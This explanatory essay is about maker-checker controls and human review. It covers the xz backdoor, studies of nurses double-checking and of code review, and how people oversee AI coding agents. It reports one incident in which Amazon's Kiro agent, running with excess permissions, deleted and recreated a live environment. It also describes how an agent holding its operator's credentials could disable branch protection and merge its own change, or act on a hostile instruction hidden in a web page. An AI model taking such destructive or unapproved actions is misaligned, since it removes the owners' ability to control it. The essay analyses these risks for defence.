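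At first, Jia Tan's code needed someone else's approval. Git records both the author of a commit and the *committer*, who adds it to the repository. joeyh (2024) pointed out in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* that many commits with Tan as author had Lasse Collin, the project's founder, as committer, so Collin had apparently added Tan's work himself. Tan later became co-maintainer, which allowed him to add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

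Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the attack after wondering why remote logins were using so much processing power. He published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). No approval rule or signature had stopped the affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

A two-party rule would have required Tan to get another trusted person's approval for every commit. The risk of exposure might have deterred him or forced him to try a different method. But the project had few possible reviewers. Of the 2,657 contributions counted in a paper hosted by the University of Calgary, people other than Tan and Collin made only 110. The reviewer would nearly always have been Collin, who already trusted Tan's work.

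Even a suspicious reviewer would have had trouble seeing the attack, because Tan hid the harmful program in compressed files that looked like samples for testing xz. A diff of such a file is meaningless to a human reader. SLSA advises platforms to help people interpret files other than plain text, but no display can reliably reveal the purpose of deliberately disguised data. A reviewer could have asked how Tan made the files and insisted on a script to regenerate them.

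Freund found that one part of the backdoor was in the *tarballs*, the packaged copies of the source code that a maintainer prepares for each release, but not in the repository. This part activated the hidden program during the build. Projects like xz often add automatically generated files to their tarballs, so a difference from the repository didn't look suspicious in itself. A two-party rule at the merge would not have applied to a file that Tan added afterwards. To cover that file, the project would have needed a server that built each tarball from the approved revision, or a second person who built it independently and compared the results.

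Signatures gave no protection against Tan either. Liguori (2024) inferred in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the attacker had access to the project's signing key. A valid signature on the release would have shown only that it came from someone the project trusted, and the project trusted Tan.

If Tan was a single human being, he would also have met SLSA's definition of a trusted person, which requires the organisation's permission but not proof of identity. Nobody has publicly established who he was. LWN describes the name as a probable alias for "person or persons unknown". An attacker prepared to spend two years earning trust for one identity might do the same for two, and then approve his own changes from the second account. A company can make this harder by meeting its employees and checking their documents, but volunteer projects often know contributors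 only by their email addresses and code.

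## How much a human checker catches

An honest maker and an honest checker with separate accounts can still let a wrong payment through. How often this happens depends on how many mistakes the maker makes and on the checker's *detection rate*, the share of those mistakes that the checker finds.

### The arithmetic of one checker and two

If the maker gets a fraction e of items wrong and the checker has a detection rate d, the fraction of items that pass with an error is:

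e × (1 − d)

Suppose the clerks at a large firm enter 10,000 payments a year and get 1% of them wrong. A checker who finds 80% of those 100 errors lets 20 through. These rates are illustrative.

The formula treats the maker's error rate as fixed, but a maker who knows that someone will check her work may take less care. At a detection rate of 80%, her error rate would have to rise from 1% to 5% to cancel the benefit of the check. At a detection rate of 30%, a rise to about 1.4% would be enough.

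A second checker helps a great deal if the two people's misses are unrelated. If each misses 20% of the errors, only 4% (20% of 20%) get past both. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) does the same calculation for inspectors who each find 70% of faulty components. Two would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%. But Cymek warns that people who check the same work are rarely independent in practice.

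Two checkers have *correlated misses* if they tend to overlook the same errors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each of them misses an error. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is:

q₁q₂ + r√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. If each checker misses 20%, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.16r.

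| Correlation r | Probability that both miss an error | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 12 |
| 1 | 20% | 20 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches 8 of the 20 errors the first missed, half as many as an independent checker would catch. At a correlation of 1, the second checker catches none of them.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 80 of 100 errors are obvious, and each checker misses 5% of them. The other 20 are well hidden, and each checker misses 80% of those. Each checker then misses 4 obvious errors and 16 hidden ones, or 20 in all. Both will miss about 13 of the hidden errors (80% of 80% of 20), whereas they would both miss only about 4 errors if all 100 were equally hard to spot. Keeping the checkers apart won't change this, but giving them different evidence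 might, because an error that is invisible on the payment screen may be obvious to someone who phones the supplier.

A checker can also reject correct items. If he wrongly queries 2% of the 9,900 correct payments, he raises 198 false alarms while finding 80 real errors. About seven in ten of his queries are then unfounded, and the makers may stop taking them seriously.

### Two nurses and one dose

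Some of the most detailed measurements come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The nurse who prepares the dose is the maker, and the second nurse is the checker. Usually nothing physically stops the first nurse from giving the medicine before the second has checked it.

From April to September 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney and recorded how they prepared, checked and gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The reviewer counted 72 errors per 100 doses where nurses carried out the double-check, and 71 where they skipped it or left it incomplete. After adjusting for differences in nurses, patients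 and ward conditions, the researchers found that double-checking had no significant effect on the number of errors or their potential severity.

These error rates look alarming partly because the reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could have several errors. Almost 60% of the doses had none.

The way nurses checked may explain the result. Under the hospital's policy, the second nurse was supposed to make an *independent* check, reading the chart and working out the dose without hearing her colleague's answer. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses received an independent check. For 3,296 doses the check was *primed*, meaning one nurse gave the other at least one of the details she was supposed to verify. Someone who already expects a particular answer is more likely to see it. In the building firm, Ruth would prime Daniel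 by asking, "It ends in 9026, doesn't it?" To check independently, Daniel would get the number from the supplier himself before looking at hers.

The Sydney comparison is limited because nurses followed the rule so often that only 231 doses lacked a complete double-check, and those doses may have been simpler than the rest. The margin of error is also wide, so the odds of an error with a double-check could be anywhere from about a third lower to about a fifth higher. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from primed checks than against a small one.

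For another 1,577 doses, policy let nurses choose whether to ask for a double-check, and they did so for 416. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. A colleague may pay more attention to a nurse who is unsure and wants help than to one who needs a signature. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in other ways, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

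Each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. The researchers estimated that the required checks used about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

The Sydney study could not show whether independent checks work, because its nurses rarely made them. A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In 41 two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes making independent double-checks. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs found 77.7%.

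If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, two nurses who each found 66.3% would together have found almost 89%. Solving the formula for r gives a correlation of about 0.5. This figure is rough because it assumes the nurses looked as hard in pairs as alone, and the trial suggests some didn't.

Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73% of the errors alone but only 67% with independent double-checks. The drop could be due to chance, but not to both checkers missing the same errors, because such a pair should still do as well as either checker alone. The less experienced nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they worked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the colleague who would check after them. For experienced nurses, the second check raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%.

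Earlier research is mixed. A systematic review of work up to October 2018 found 13 studies of double-checking medicines and rated only three as good. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. In one of the good studies, from a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked. In another, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs. That difference could be due to chance, and the groups handled different drugs.

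The review also included a 1992 trial on wards for elderly patients, covering more than 129,000 doses. The trial recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 3.0 without. These rates are hundreds of times lower than Sydney's. The patients and medicines were different, and so was the counting method, which relied on charts and staff incident reports. A hospital that uses such reports to judge its double-checks may be counting only a small fraction of its errors.

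The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply to the systematic review, accepts that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. The 2026 trial partly supports this view, since independent checks found more errors, though only experienced nurses showed this benefit. The trial does not support making every nurse double-check every dose.

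### Typing records twice

In clinical trials, staff often copy patients' details from paper forms into a database. In *double data entry*, two people type the same form separately, and a program lists every difference for someone to resolve. The check is independent because neither typist needs to see the other's work.

In a pooled analysis of published error rates, single entry produced about 29 errors per 10,000 fields and double entry about 14. The two figures come largely from different projects, so they show only roughly how much the second typist helps. The rate was far higher, about 657 per 10,000, when staff picked information out of patients' medical records. Typing a form twice can't remove those errors, because both typists copy the same wrong value.

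In a 2011 experiment, researchers randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods for entering 30 sheets of data. Some typed everything once, some typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper, and some typed it twice and resolved the mismatches. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than those who made no check.

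The result suggests that retyping is also better than checking by eye for large bank payments, at least for details such as account numbers that two people can copy from the same source.

### Finding planted defects in code

A code reviewer usually has no second version to compare with the first. Owen had to work out what Priya's change would do if a clerk submitted two payments at once. To measure how well people do this, researchers plant known defects in a program and count how many the reviewers find.

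In an experiment with 308 engineers, published in 2008, the best reviewer was about ten times as effective as the worst, so an average detection rate may be a poor guide to any one reviewer. Under a rule that accepts approval from anyone on the team, the best and worst reviewers count equally. Two-person teams in the experiment did significantly better than individuals, while a checklist made no significant difference.

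Instructions also affect what a reviewer catches. In a 2022 online experiment with 150 participants, most of them experienced professionals, reviewers asked to pay particular attention to security were about eight times as likely as the others to find a planted security flaw. Giving them a security checklist as well, even one tailored to the code, brought no significant further improvement.

Telling a reviewer what kind of problem to look for differs from priming because it doesn't give them the answer. "Check whether someone could get round the payment limit" directs the reviewer's attention to the right place, whereas "I've made sure nobody can get round the payment limit" gives them a reason to stop looking.

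The detection rate in these experiments probably differs from that of an ordinary working team. The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code and knew they were in a study. A colleague of the code's author knows the program better, but may have many other reviews to finish.

### Why checkers miss errors

People sometimes make less effort on a shared task than on one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Cymek describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. The second reviewer spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. A very good maker's changes may therefore be checked less carefully. In another experiment, on monitoring an automated chemical plant, two people together verified about as many of the system's decisions as one person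 did alone.

Cymek ran two experiments using images that resembled mammograms. In each, about 20 people searched for rare targets alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one inspecting each image after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, Cymek found no sign of loafing. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

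A second person looks more useful in the mammogram results than in the Sydney study. This may be because every second inspector in Cymek's experiments had to search the images and record a result, while a nurse can complete a primed check by agreeing with her colleague.

Rank and confidence can also stop a checker from objecting. In the simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, some second nurses falsely reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, and some hurried her along. The first nurse might have caught the error if she had worked alone.

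Repetition makes errors harder to notice, especially when they are rare. Breast-cancer screening finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 cases, and research on such searches shows that people often miss rare targets. Airports try to counteract this by inserting false images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, so that screeners find something more often. A checker in an accounts office has the same problem. If 1% of payments contain errors, the checker sees 99 good payments for every bad one.

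Time pressure limits how much a checker can examine. A checker who has to clear 400 items in an hour has nine seconds for each. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, the main obstacles to double-checking on wards include frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded surroundings, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk is low.

Checkers often skip part of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Almost half checked the dose, but fewer than 30% checked any of the other items. Only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form.

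Completing every step would prevent only some errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in mock emergencies that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error but failed to recognise it, so a longer checklist could have helped only with the other 15.

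When a screen doesn't make clear what a change will do, as with Citibank's Revlon payment, even attentive checkers can miss errors, and the correlation between their misses moves towards 1.

### Checking work done by a machine

People can also come to rely on a machine that is usually right. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others could see marks from a robot that they believed had inspected the boards first. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

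Both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards without rushing. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people working with the robot kept looking over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a firm can't detect this kind of lapse by recording how long its checkers keep each item open.

Together, the robot and a student still caught about 98% of the 96 defects, provided the student didn't remove any correct marks. The robot marked 91, and the students added 3.3 on average. Relying on the robot made the students' check less valuable, but the combination was still no worse than a person working alone.

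A person checking an AI coding agent has both its code and its actions to examine. The code appears in a diff before the merge. While writing it, the agent may ask permission to run a command, read a file or connect to a website, and the developer approves or refuses. If a command deletes customer records, the damage is done before anyone opens a pull request, and the diff may not show it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents about seven types of action. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. This was most common for using the internet or an outside service (36%) and least common for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%).

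Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance. A team could therefore be badly mistaken if it judges how well its developers supervise an agent by how well they review code.

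Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, and the association remained. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive.

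Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. The diff may give them something definite to check, or cautious people may be more likely to read diffs.

The survey can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the requests developers approved without close review were harmful. The survey also relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour. The researchers received 583 submissions and discarded 380, many because people had finished suspiciously fast. The remaining respondents are not a representative sample of developers.

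Their answers about code review suggest that the checker's job is getting harder. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and 51% struggled to find problems in plausible-looking code. Only 21% said they relied on another developer to review the agent's code. For many of the others, the person who gave the agent its task may also be the only human who examines the result.

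### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering too many requests. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant approval leads to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend saving human attention for moments of high uncertainty, actions that affect other people, and important changes that are hard to undo. They did not test this on users, but the experiments on rare targets and repetitive checks make it plausible.

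A software company can easily measure the share of permission prompts that its users accept, but this acceptance rate is a poor measure of attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are harmful. A perfect checker would accept 99.5%, and someone who approved everything without reading would accept 100%. The useful figure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse. A company can find it only by working out afterwards which requests were harmful or by planting some in a safe test environment.

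A human checker can catch more harmful requests when asked to approve fewer requests overall. As an invented example, suppose 90% of an agent's harmful requests involve deleting data, sending something outside the company or changing a live system. A developer who reviews only those types of request and recognises 80% of the harmful ones stops 72% of all harmful requests. If the same developer had to approve every request, fatigue might reduce that to 30%. The advantage disappears if the company holds the wrong types of action for approval.

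Some experienced users appear to supervise an agent instead of approving each action. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users both allowed automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works better for changes the user can undo than for commands that do permanent damage.

Public descriptions of agents rarely make clear when a person can step in. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources. Of these, 40 clearly explained how agents use tools, but only 6 clearly explained where the checkpoints are. They chose detailed sources, so others may well explain even less. Developers may also have controls that they don't describe publicly.

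### More changes and the same number of reviewers

An agent can increase the number of changes without increasing the time available to review them. Suppose Priya's company used to merge 500 changes a month and now merges 1,000, with the same reviewers working the same hours. Each change gets half as much attention, unless the reviewers were wasting time before or the new changes are easier to read.

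Companies often look at the *revert rate*, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, but it can stay the same while reviewers become much less effective if makers submit fewer flawed changes. Suppose the rate was 2% before a company adopted the agent and is still 2% now. If 10% of the old changes were flawed and reviewers found 80% of the flaws, then by the formula for one checker, 2% of submitted changes got through with a flaw. If 4% of the new changes are flawed and reviewers find half of them, the result is again 2%.

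The agent may also make more mistakes than people did, while reviewers who distrust it catch more of them. The revert rate depends on both the maker and the checker, so it can't measure either one alone.

The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays flat. The company's revert rate is still 2%, but it used to revert 10 changes a month and now reverts 20. Customers are worse off if each failure interrupts their work.

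Many flaws never lead to a revert. A developer may repair a bad change with a new one, or leave it in place because too much later work depends on it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years. Gradual decline is especially easy to miss. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Teams seldom revert a change just because it is longer than it needs to be.

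A flat revert rate is still reasonable evidence against a sudden surge of obvious failures. If the agent's changes had begun to break the live system often, developers would probably have undone many of them, and the rate would have risen. This holds only if the company compares changes of the same age, because last week's changes have had less time to go wrong than last year's.

The company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting known flaws in some changes and counting how many the reviewers find, as airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons. The gate must reject every change with a planted flaw, even if a reviewer approves it, and the planted flaws need to be about as hard to find as real ones.

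Another way to estimate a checker's detection rate is to have two people review the same changes separately. Suppose Owen finds 40 flaws and a colleague finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Owen found 24 of the colleague's 30, which suggests a detection rate of 80%. His 40 flaws would then be 80% of the total, making 50 in all. Together the two reviewers found 46, so about 4 remain. But this estimate assumes that their misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw, Owen's true detection rate is lower than 80% and more than 4 flaws remain.

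## When there is only one operator

Two reviewers can each catch some of what the other misses, but many people who handle money or software have no colleague. Leah runs a one-person company that sells an appointment-booking program to hairdressers. She writes the code, pays the bills and answers customers' emails. When she pays her designer £900 or releases a new version, nobody else in the company can act as checker. She is an *operator*, the one person responsible for a workflow with no second human.

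If the system compares only account names, Leah could approve her own changes from a second account. The second login might help a little against a thief who has stolen only one of her passwords. But Leah brings the same knowledge and motives to both accounts, so she will probably miss her own mistakes, and she won't report her own fraud. The record of a second account's approval may also mislead a customer or an auditor into relying on a review that never took place.

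### What auditors accept from small organisations

A *compensating control* is a substitute safeguard for an organisation that can't provide two separate parties. US government auditors have long accepted the idea. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets internal control standards for federal agencies in the Green Book. The 2014 edition required managers to design other controls against fraud, waste and abuse if they had too few staff to separate duties. The 2025 edition, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, still has a section on segregation of duties. It took effect with fiscal year 2026 and includes an appendix with examples of preventive and detective controls, according to GAO's overview page, *The Green Book*. State and local governments and nonprofits may also adopt the standards.

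In 2006, COSO, a committee of American accounting and auditing bodies, suggested that managers of smaller public companies read reports of individual transactions, compare some of the transactions with the original documents, count assets from time to time and review reconciliations.

This advice works when one clerk does all the bookkeeping and the owner reviews the results, but Leah is both clerk and owner. If she reviews her own transaction report, she may catch a mistake, but the review doesn't check her honesty. A one-person company has to find its second party outside the company.

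### Projects with one maintainer

Volunteer software projects often have the same problem. Scorecard, a program from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates projects from 0 to 10 on various security practices. Its code review check looks at roughly the last 30 commits. A project loses 7 points for one unreviewed human change and another 3 for several, so a project whose maintainer works alone scores zero. Scorecard's documentation describes universal review as infeasible for a project with only one active participant, but the check scores these projects the same way as others.

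Scorecard's low score for a project with one maintainer is harsh but defensible, because users face the same risk whether the maintainer refused a review or couldn't get one. The score describes the project rather than the maintainer's diligence.

A separate check scores branch protection in tiers. A project gets 3 points for preventing people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. To reach 6, it must require at least one reviewer, among other things. Requiring tests to pass before a merge is in the next tier, and Scorecard gives no points for a tier until the project has completed the one below. A solo maintainer who can't require a reviewer therefore gets no credit here for requiring tests, though a different check gives some credit for running them. find-my-files' *OpenSSF Scorecard*, the notes of one such project, predicts that a solo maintainer will normally score in the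 middle of the range.

Scorecard's branch protection score measures settings, so a solo maintainer could raise it without getting any review. She could require two reviewers but exempt herself as the only administrator. Under the published scoring, that could earn 9 out of 10, since only the last tier requires the rules to cover administrators. The code review check would still detect the missing reviews, because it examines actual commits. But it also counts a change as reviewed if one account wrote it and another merged it, so she could pass by using a second account. Scorecard's documentation warns that a reviewer may be the same person using a "sock puppet" account. The project also describes its checks as heuristics with false positives and false negatives.

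It is hard to tell from public records how many projects have only one maintainer. Lists of accounts that can publish a package include people who left years ago and may include the same person twice, and lists of recent contributors include people who can't approve changes. Having two maintainers is also not always safer than having one, since one of the two maintainers xz had for a time was the attacker.

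The xz attack also complicates Scorecard's main advice to solo maintainers, which is to recruit others to review changes, ideally from different organisations. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz, recruited a second maintainer, who then planted the backdoor. A lone maintainer can reduce this danger by letting a newcomer review and approve the maintainer's changes, but not merge changes or publish releases.

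### Six substitutes compared

Leah has several ways to replace part of what a colleague would do. The table covers the four dangers that maker-checker control guards against, for the case where Leah has an AI agent helping her.

| Control | Error | Fraud by the operator | Stolen account | Agent exceeding its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside co-signer, such as an accountant | Yes, if the co-signer sees the invoice or the code | Yes, if Leah can't remove the co-signer alone | Yes, if the co-signer has a separate login | Yes, if the co-signer knows what Leah asked for |
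| Limit set by a bank or platform | Only errors above the limit | Only if Leah can't raise it | Limits the loss, if the thief can't raise it | Limits the damage, if the agent can't raise it |
| Delay followed by a second look | Some, but Leah may repeat a misunderstanding | No | Yes, if Leah hears about the change and can cancel it | Yes, if she compares the result with her request |
| Separate signing device | A few, if its screen shows the change clearly | No | Yes, unless the thief also has the device or tricks Leah into using it | Yes, if she reads before she presses the button |
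| Automated tests | Yes, for errors someone anticipated | No, because Leah can change the tests | Little, if the thief can change them too | Some, if the agent can't edit them |
| Later reconciliation by an outsider | Yes, but after the event | Yes, if the records come straight from the bank or platform | Yes, but perhaps too late to recover the money | Yes, but after the damage |

Leah can't defraud herself, so the fraud column matters only when other people have something at stake. If she takes deposits on behalf of hairdressers, or her program runs on their computers, they have good reason to want a control she can't remove. A sole trader who spends only his own money can reasonably ignore that column.

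Whoever can change a control's settings can escape it. Leah can shorten her own waiting period, rewrite her tests or press the button on her signing device, so none of these restrains her if she is dishonest. An accountant with the right to approve payments does restrain her, provided the bank won't let Leah cancel that right or reset the accountant's password on her own. If she can do either, she can bypass the accountant whenever she wants.

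The same point applies to a thief. A £1,000 daily limit is worth little if the password that sends a payment can also raise the limit. If it can't, Leah can work out the most she could lose:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

If she reads her bank alerts every evening, the limit keeps her loss to about £1,000. If she ignores them during a week's holiday, a thief who took the limit each day could steal £7,000. She could reduce that loss by lowering the limit before she leaves or by asking her accountant to read the alerts.

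A delay helps with mistakes that come from haste or pressure. If the bank holds every payment to a new account for two days, Leah is less likely to lose money to a fraudster who poses as her designer and demands payment within the hour. A delay helps less with a mistaken belief, because she will probably still believe it two days later. By the earlier formula, if she misses 20 of 100 errors on each check and the correlation between her misses is 0.75, she misses 16 both times. Using different evidence for the second check would lower that number.

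An outside co-signer is the closest substitute for a colleague, but may know too little to object. An accountant can tell that a £900 invoice is unusual for Leah's business, but probably not whether her new code will expose customers' phone numbers. Leah might do better to swap reviews with another solo developer, as long as they don't start approving each other's work out of courtesy.

Having an outsider reconcile the accounts takes less time, and an accountant who gets statements directly from the bank can discover fraud that Leah tries to hide. But a yearly review may find a false payment eleven months after the recipient has spent the money.

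### Who is the maker of an agent's change?

Suppose Leah asks an AI agent to delete the records of customers who cancelled more than a year ago. The agent writes the deletion script and submits it. The agent is the maker by the usual definition, because it prepared the change, and Leah seems to be a separate party who can check it.

Leah can catch mistakes the agent makes in carrying out her request. If its script would delete everyone who hasn't booked for a year, including customers who still pay, she can compare the script with her request and reject it. But suppose she has forgotten that some of the customers who cancelled are owed refunds, and the company needs their records to pay them. She approves the script because it matches her request, and nobody else has checked the request for her error.

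The same holds for fraud, since a dishonest developer could ask an agent to write a backdoor and then approve it as the "second" party. Leah is therefore a real checker for errors in the agent's work, but she is one of the makers when the problem is an error in her instructions or her own dishonesty.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write a change and open a pull request by itself. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if the repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the work does not count towards the required number. If Leah has set her repository to require one approval and asks Copilot for a change, she must find another reviewer, turn off the requirement or use her exemption as an administrator.

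In a team, the rule stops Owen from having Copilot write a change to the payment limits and then approving it himself. Without the rule, the record would show an author and a different approver. But the platform can apply the rule only if it has a record of who gave the instructions. If Owen runs another company's agent through a separate bot account, that record must link the account to him.

GitHub also has a safeguard that one person can operate alone. *Workflows* are automated jobs, such as tests, that GitHub runs on a proposed change. By default, they don't start when Copilot uploads code, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. Someone must first inspect the change and click a button, and GitHub recommends particular care with changes to the workflow files themselves. GitHub's instructions don't call for a second person, so Leah can keep this protection, though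 she can also set Copilot's workflows to run without approval.

SLSA's rules differ from GitHub's but lead to nearly the same result. Only humans can be trusted persons, so if the agent uploads a change, two trusted persons have to review it, and Leah can be only one of them. If Leah uploads the agent's code under her own name, she counts as one trusted person and needs one more.

When Copilot uploads a change that Owen asked for, GitHub doesn't count Owen's approval, while SLSA can count him as one of the two reviewers. If the repository requires one approval, GitHub could merge the change after only Priya has approved it, whereas SLSA would also require Owen to agree to the final version. SLSA's rule is safer because asking for a change isn't the same as agreeing to the result.

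SLSA's exception for trusted robots fits a general coding agent badly. It says that no one person may control the robot's identity or code, but it doesn't mention instructions. Leah can't rewrite the model behind her agent, but she can tell it to write almost anything, which gives her much the same power as rewriting a simpler robot. She can still meet SLSA's lower levels honestly. Level 2 is intended for organisations of any size, and neither it nor Level 3 requires a second person.

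Under Scorecard's older distinction between bots and people, a project loses 3 points for an unreviewed change from a bot and 7 for a single unreviewed change from a person. If all the recent changes come from bots, the check is inconclusive. This makes sense for a program like Dependabot that only updates libraries. But if Leah's agent commits under an account that Scorecard recognises as a bot, her project could score better for code that no human has read than for code she wrote carefully herself.

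### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is stricter about responsibility than about disclosure. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a proposed change, or *patch*, certifying their right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds a bug must leave its report for the human to review and never send anything itself.

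Until recently, contributors also had to mark such patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, which at first named the agent and the model version. In July 2026 Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten this to "LLM". Brauner argued that naming products gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet added that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags from patches. An earlier version of the kernel document adopted the shorter form, but a later version dropped the tag.

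On 8 October 2026, about 30 senior Linux kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the rule requiring contributors to tag changes made with AI. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives low compliance as the main reason. In one development cycle, about 10% of changes (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. A share of changes isn't directly comparable to a share of contributors, but even a much lower guess would imply that many people left the tag off. Some hadn't read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said he expected contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

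Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) contrasts this with other open-source projects, most of which, it says, have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. The kernel can drop the label partly because a maintainer normally decides whether to accept each patch. The sign-off identifies a responsible maker, and the maintainer provides the check. If Leah copies the kernel's rule, her sign-off will show customers whom to blame for a bad release, but it won't mean that anyone else has looked at the release.

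### An agent with the operator's credentials

So far, Leah's agent has submitted changes and she has approved them. That arrangement works only if the agent cannot approve its own work. Many coding tools run on the user's own computer and can use the passwords and access keys stored there. If Leah's agent has her GitHub key, it can open a pull request, switch off the branch protection and merge the change, because Leah can do all three, and the log will record each action under her name.

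The system then can't apply a different rule to the agent, because maker-checker software compares identities and here there is only one. Telling the agent to wait for approval may work most of the time, but the system doesn't enforce that instruction. An agent that misunderstands it, or that encounters a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, can still proceed. Leah also can't tell from the log afterwards which actions were hers.

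Giving the agent its own account with fewer rights avoids most of this. If that account can propose changes but not merge them, the platform will block any merge the agent attempts. The separation holds only while the agent can't reach Leah's credentials by another route, such as a browser in which she is still logged in.

### The Kiro outage

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, shows what can happen when an agent has its operator's permissions. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report published two months later. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

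Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs approval from two people before it can put changes into effect, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*. But in the December incident it was running with its operator's permissions, and a human error had given that person more access than expected. Amazon employees quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of a Financial Times article, said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator.

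Amazon disputes the emphasis, calling the interruption brief and blaming a misconfigured role that had broader permissions than it should have. It says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. The Decoder places that region in mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

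The accounts also differ on a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet the Financial Times quotes the company as saying that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if something went wrong outside AWS's customer-facing services.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the December outage, and less about what happened. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the same environment. But an engineer who meant to make a small repair would probably have hesitated before deleting all of it. The normal requirement for two approvals was meant to force that pause, and the excess permissions removed it. Amazon's new safeguards support this reading, since they include mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

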